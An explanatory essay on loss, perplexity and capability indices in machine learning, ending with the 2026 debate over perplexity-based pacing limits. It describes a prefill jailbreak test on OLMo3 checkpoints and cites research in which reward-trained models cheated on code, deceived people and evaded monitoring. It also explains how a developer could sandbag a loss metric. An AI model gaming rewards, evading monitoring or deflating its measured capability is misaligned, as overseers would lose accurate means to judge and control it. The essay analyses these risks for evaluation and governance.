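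In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of object. As a shortcut, they added a tiny box whose position revealed the right answer. Classifiers trained with the box relied on it, while those trained without it ignored it. The researchers could join the two types of classifier with a simple curved path of low loss but not with a straight one, even after matching their units.

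Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two solutions are not linearly connected after their neurons are matched, they must rely on different features of the input. They proved this only for a simplified network, and in practice the loss could also rise along the line between two networks because the matching program missed the right match. They also accept that linearly connected networks may use different features, so a linear connection doesn't show that two networks use the same ones.

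The conjecture led to a method for removing a shortcut. Developers often try to correct a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of better examples. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier, 60% of whose training pictures contained the box, on 2,500 pictures without boxes. In a second version, they added two terms to the loss. One rewarded a barrier between the new parameters and the old ones, and the other made the network's internal activity similar with and without the box.

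| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right answer | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right position, random photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

Someone who tested the two classifiers only on pictures without boxes would slightly prefer the first. But the first classifier follows the box even when the photograph shows something else. The second ignores the box, and on random photographs it does about as well as guessing. The method worked less well on a harder set of photographs with 100 kinds of object, where adding the box still raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%.

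### Measuring the volume around a solution

Barriers describe pairs of networks. To describe a single network, many researchers have used sharpness, with mixed results. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the total curvature was 8.0 around the ordinary model and 19.3 around the sabotaged one. The flatter model did better on later tasks, as in their other comparisons. But Juneja and colleagues found sharpness a poor guide. Sharpness can also change when the weights are rescaled, even if the network still computes the same function. For the loss (ab − 1)², for example, the total curvature is 4 when a = 1 and b = 1, and about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1.

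The local learning coefficient is an alternative from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It measures how fast the volume of good settings around a solution shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient as

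λ = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]

where the limit takes ε to zero. With one parameter, the volume is just a length. Suppose one network has the loss w² and another has w⁴, so that both have a minimum of zero at w = 0.

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −√ε to √ε | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

For w², halving ε multiplies the length by 2^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, halving ε multiplies the length by 2^(−1/4), so λ is 1/4. We can read the coefficient λ as the number of extra bits we need to specify a good enough w each time we halve the permitted loss, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

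If the loss is a sum of ten such squares, one for each of ten parameters, the coefficient is 5, and adding a parameter that has no effect leaves it at 5. In simple cases like this, the coefficient is half the number of parameters that affect the loss, so researchers use it to measure how complex a solution is. Curvature can't replace it because curvature doesn't always distinguish a parameter that affects the loss from one that doesn't. At w = 0, the curvature of w⁴ is zero, the same as for a parameter with no effect, but the coefficient is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the parameter with no effect.

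The coefficient also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection. For the loss (ab − 1)², the good settings form a thin strip around the curve ab = 1. The strip is thinner at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width shrinks in proportion to √ε at both points, so λ is 1/2 at both. Because λ depends only on this scaling, it is also the same for w² and 100w², so measuring how steep a minimum is requires a different measure.

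Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead make many small random changes to the parameters, with a pull towards low loss and towards the original solution, and record how much the loss rises:

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

Here n is the number of examples and β adjusts the strength of the pull towards low loss. If that is the only pull, the average loss nearby is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula correctly gives 1/2 and 1/4.

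### Developmental stages and single attention heads

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. The loss fell fairly smoothly, but the coefficient had turning points, which the researchers used to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which pairs of tokens often occur together, and then longer phrases. Next, some of its attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, specialised in the previous token. The model then developed copying components called induction heads, and in the final stage it settled down. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, reports that the stages match changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

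They also trained an even smaller transformer to fit linear equations to examples in its input. In two of its stages, the coefficient fell while the loss stayed almost constant, and parts of the network became simpler. Someone watching only the loss would probably have thought nothing was happening. POLCA, the method Kangaslahti and colleagues used to find hidden breakthroughs, divides up changes in the loss on single examples, so it might also miss a reorganisation that leaves those losses unchanged.

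A coefficient for the whole network cannot show which part has changed. Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the parameters of one attention head at a time and kept the rest fixed. The heads' coefficients were similar early in training and diverged later. When a clustering program grouped the heads by the shapes of their coefficient curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple procedures, such as copying or matching brackets, while heads with high coefficients had memorised many phrases.

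The researchers also changed the data on which they measured the loss. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, the researchers disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions suffered most. The predictions that suffered most without the higher-coefficient head involved more punctuation and special characters. This check supports the method better than the clusters alone, because it confirmed in another way what the researchers had inferred from the coefficient.

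Both studies used tiny models, and estimates for large ones are much less certain. Wang and colleagues note that the theory assumes a network at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They also say that nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer, so they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, though they have some reason to trust how the estimates rank different heads. The estimates also depend on several settings the researcher must choose, such as the size of the random changes.

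A critic might add that the local learning coefficient is itself a single number. Two networks can have the same coefficient and nothing else in common. If one network's loss depends only on w₁ and the other's only on w₂, both may have a coefficient of 1/2, which doesn't show what either has learned. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using many coefficients, one for each head, kind of text and point in training, and by checking them against other evidence. Their results support measuring networks with several well-chosen numbers.

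### Low training loss and behaviour on new inputs

A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may face the same problem as McCoy and colleagues. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is rude and every harmless one is polite. A chatbot that learned to refuse harmful requests and one that learned to refuse rude requests could both reach a loss close to zero. If somebody politely asked how to poison a neighbour, only the first would refuse.

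Keeping a separate loss for every training example would not show which chatbot is safe. None of the examples separates the two rules, so the two chatbots could have the same loss on each of them. This differs from the hidden breakthroughs, where the information existed but the average concealed it.

There is some direct evidence that models with similar training can differ in this way. Wen and colleagues took two saved copies of OLMo3, one from after 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one from after 4.9 trillion that had done badly. They gave both the same further training, with 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then attacked each one by writing the start of its answer, as if it had already agreed to a harmful request. The earlier copy resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. In another test, they trained saved copies on insecure code, which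 can cause broader misbehaviour. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Further training may also leave the original rule in place, as it did when Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on pictures without boxes. If a chatbot has learned to detect rudeness instead of harm, more examples of polite, harmless requests won't correct it.

Testing the models on polite but harmful requests would expose the difference, as pictures of dogs indoors would for the huskies, but somebody has to think of the test first. Juneja and colleagues' barriers are interesting partly because they appeared on ordinary data, so nobody had to identify the shortcut beforehand. A barrier can be a sign that two models learned different rules, but the developer still has to find out which, if either, learned the right one.

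## Loss as a yardstick of a model's capability

A test can expose a fault only if somebody thinks of the test, but developers can measure a model's loss on new text without thinking of any particular question. A large enough collection of text contains a little of almost everything people know. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program takes some idea of what the program does. If a model has to know a great deal to predict well, its loss is also a rough measure of its knowledge, and this is the best argument for using a single number in machine learning.

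### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in units called nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model's average loss is 2 nats per token, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, researchers use "log-perplexity" and "loss" for the same quantity.

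The loss also shows how far a model could compress a text, with a lower loss giving a smaller file. A standard coding method stores a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a text on which the model's loss is 2 nats per token would take up about 2.9 bits per token.

Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models split the text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model splits a file of 4,000 characters into 1,000 tokens, and another splits it into 800. If both have a total loss of 1,000 nats, they predict the file equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2.7 and the second 3.5. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens gives 0.25 nats per character for both.

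### From loss to performance on tasks

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models. As CoRecursive, a programming podcast, recounts, they found that the loss on new text falls as a power law in computing power, data and parameters. For computing power C, the law has the form

L = (C₀ / C)^α

With an exponent α of 0.05, close to the measured value, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later versions of the law add a constant because no model can predict the random parts of a text, such as a stranger's telephone number.

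Scaling laws let developers forecast the loss of a large model from models trained with much less computing power. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, and also forecast its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power.

Loss can be a good guide to performance on other tasks too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, scored about the same on a range of tests once they reached the same loss. But those models shared the same kind of data, set of tokens and design. When developers change the training program, models with nearly equal losses can score very differently, as Chen and colleagues found with Nexus.

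Forecasts for single tests are much less reliable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and several co-authors traced much of this unreliability on multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and each of three wrong answers 0.1, so it picks the right one. A larger model gives the right answer 0.4, so its loss on that answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but it gives one of the wrong answers 0.5 and picks that instead. To forecast accuracy, a researcher has to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, and the loss on the right answer gives very little information about that.

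### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many tests should cancel out some of these accidents, but different models often take different tests. Tests also stop being useful for comparing the best models once they all score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts about 200 models and 40 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. This work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

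The method is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here are three imaginary models on two benchmarks with a slope of 1.

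| Model | Capability | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Second | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Third | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

If the first model took only the easy test and the second only the hard one, ranking them by their raw scores of 88% and 50% would put them in the wrong order. But other models will have taken both tests, and their results show how much the tests differ in difficulty. A program can then find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.

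The scale is easy to produce because it needs no new tests. Ho and colleagues combined it with records of computing power and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. In simulated data, they could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. They also call it over-simplified to assume that one number can capture a model's capability.

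David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), analysed test scores for more than 1,200 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. That is a large share, but the models ranged from weak to strong, and strong models tend to do better at everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together, so a single factor (mostly age) would account for much of the variance in all three. That factor would be far less useful for choosing between two fifteen-year-olds, and a single factor is similarly limited for a developer comparing the best few models.

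One line for the whole industry can also hide what individual companies are doing. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In a collection of notes begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist attributes this to an acceleration at OpenAI, which was leading at the time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a similar doubling in late 2025. Someone who looked only at the leading score might think that progress was now four times as fast, when each company had doubled its speed once. The choice of tests matters as well. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

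### Order and distance

A more basic objection is that the index may put models in the right order without measuring the distances between them. Suppose we replace every capability C with K = e^C. The formula becomes

score = K^a / (K^a + e^(aD))

and predicts exactly the same scores. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 turn into 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. If three models came out a year apart, progress was steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second, and no test result can show which scale is right.

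Distances on the first scale describe performance on benchmarks. With a slope of 1, each extra point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. But the distances don't measure how much an improvement matters. Raising a model's success rate from 0% to 1% at making scientific discoveries could matter far more than raising it from 98% to 99% at summarising emails. The ranking of models can also be uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

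Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes, however. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on a certain date, a smooth rescaling multiplies the rates just before and just after that date by the same factor, so the doubling remains. A gradual acceleration can disappear under such a rescaling. It therefore matters whether a change in trend was sudden, which is hard to tell from a handful of models.

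### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, a simpler first stage in which a model learns to compress a huge collection of data. If he is right, the loss after pretraining tracks the main source of a model's abilities.

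OpenAI measured the losses on its unpublished code, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) summarises the abilities that Pachocki matched to each level.

| Loss | Perplexity | What models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Do advanced mathematics and cybersecurity work |
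| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

One possible reason that such small differences in loss go with such large differences in ability is that most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression. If only 5% of tokens are hard, a fall of 0.15 in the average loss could come from a fall of 3 nats on each hard token, enough to raise the probability of the right token from 4% to 80%. The average doesn't show whether this happened, for the same reason that it doesn't show breakthroughs during training.

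In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.12 would take five and a half years at the earlier rate and about nine months at the later one. The power law suggests that the fall should slow instead, because it implies that each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss slightly less than the last.

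Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements, which many people had come to doubt. The more worrying reading is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces them. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Gw also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had. The fast rate would then last only until the backlog ran out. This explanation is plausible, and the results from so few models at one company can't rule it out.

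The measurements may be at fault too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the curve does not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that the set of unpublished code is small. Neither problem obviously explains a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, but the newsletter's author doubts that he is right.

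The index of benchmark scores doesn't show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation that three METR researchers offered on December 5. Their explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can get better at predicting the next token without getting better at working through a long problem, or the reverse. If so, the two numbers measure different things, and either trend could be accurate.

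### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki proposed that AI developers use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits. They would agree not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a definite milestone. Eight days later, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

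Perplexity is useful for this purpose because developers already measure it, and a number is harder to dispute than a company's written case that its model is safe. A limit on perplexity would also hold up better over time than a limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then after two years a fixed limit would allow a model that would once have needed 36 times that computing power. A limit on perplexity would not loosen in this way, because it applies to the result of pretraining rather than its inputs.

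Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had worked on the scaling laws, replied for the company on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants.

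As evidence, he compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used far more reinforcement learning for o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved enormously.

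This is strong evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of capability, but it isn't an argument against single numbers. Kaplan's capability score is a single number, and it reflects the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. The evidence also doesn't refute Pachocki, who listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties with his proposal. He can also argue that reinforcement learning draws out abilities that a better pretrained model would have more of. The two sides disagree about how far developers can get with the pretrained models they already have. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that further training of these models could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems without breaking the proposed limit.

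Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes him as calling this possibly "a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in them, like the Roomba that drove backwards. The column on Sina cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit would also free computers now used for pretraining, and reinforcement learning is an obvious use for them. Kaplan's warning is more serious than the complaint that the measure is incomplete, because an incomplete limit could increase the danger.

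Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits. They expect that a first standard, even an incomplete one, would make it easier to add limits on other kinds of progress. For example, developers could agree on one limit for loss and another for the capability score, and stop when a model reached either. Like a dashboard, this rule doesn't require converting one number into the other. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for such a rule.

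### Getting around the number

A developer that uses loss to plan its research wants the figure to be accurate. But once a limit depends on that figure, the developer benefits if a strong model appears weak. This reverses the usual problem with proxies, because the developer would improve the model while keeping the score from reflecting the improvement.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, however capable it is otherwise. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 learns to give one common symbol, which makes up 1% of the test, a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. That symbol contributes 0.2 to the average, so the model's loss rises to about 0.95, worse than GPT-4's, though a little more training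 could restore the symbol's probability.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training program and the data, or by briefly training a copy of the model to see whether its loss suddenly improves. They would find it harder to judge changes that might have an honest purpose. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or switch to a different set of tokens, and its loss on the old test would no longer measure capability in the same way.

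OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and a company whose code is repetitive will report a lower loss than one whose code is varied, even if their models are identical. This hardly matters for describing a trend within one company, because it tests every model on the same code, but a limit shared by several companies needs a common test. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could create one fairly easily, and they support the proposal only if such a party judges the results. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

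Even honest developers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements an overhang. Someone could steal them, or a company that abandoned the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly return to the level it would have reached anyway. Larsen and colleagues add that nearly every way of slowing AI down has this drawback, and that the delay may still be worthwhile. They would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well, which could not be enforced by measuring finished models.

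The curve also gives little help in deciding where to put the limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code is also unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only a seventh if it is 0.20. Pachocki mentions the unknown minimum as a difficulty. Larsen and colleagues aren't troubled by it, because they think developers should slow down now, wherever they are on the curve.
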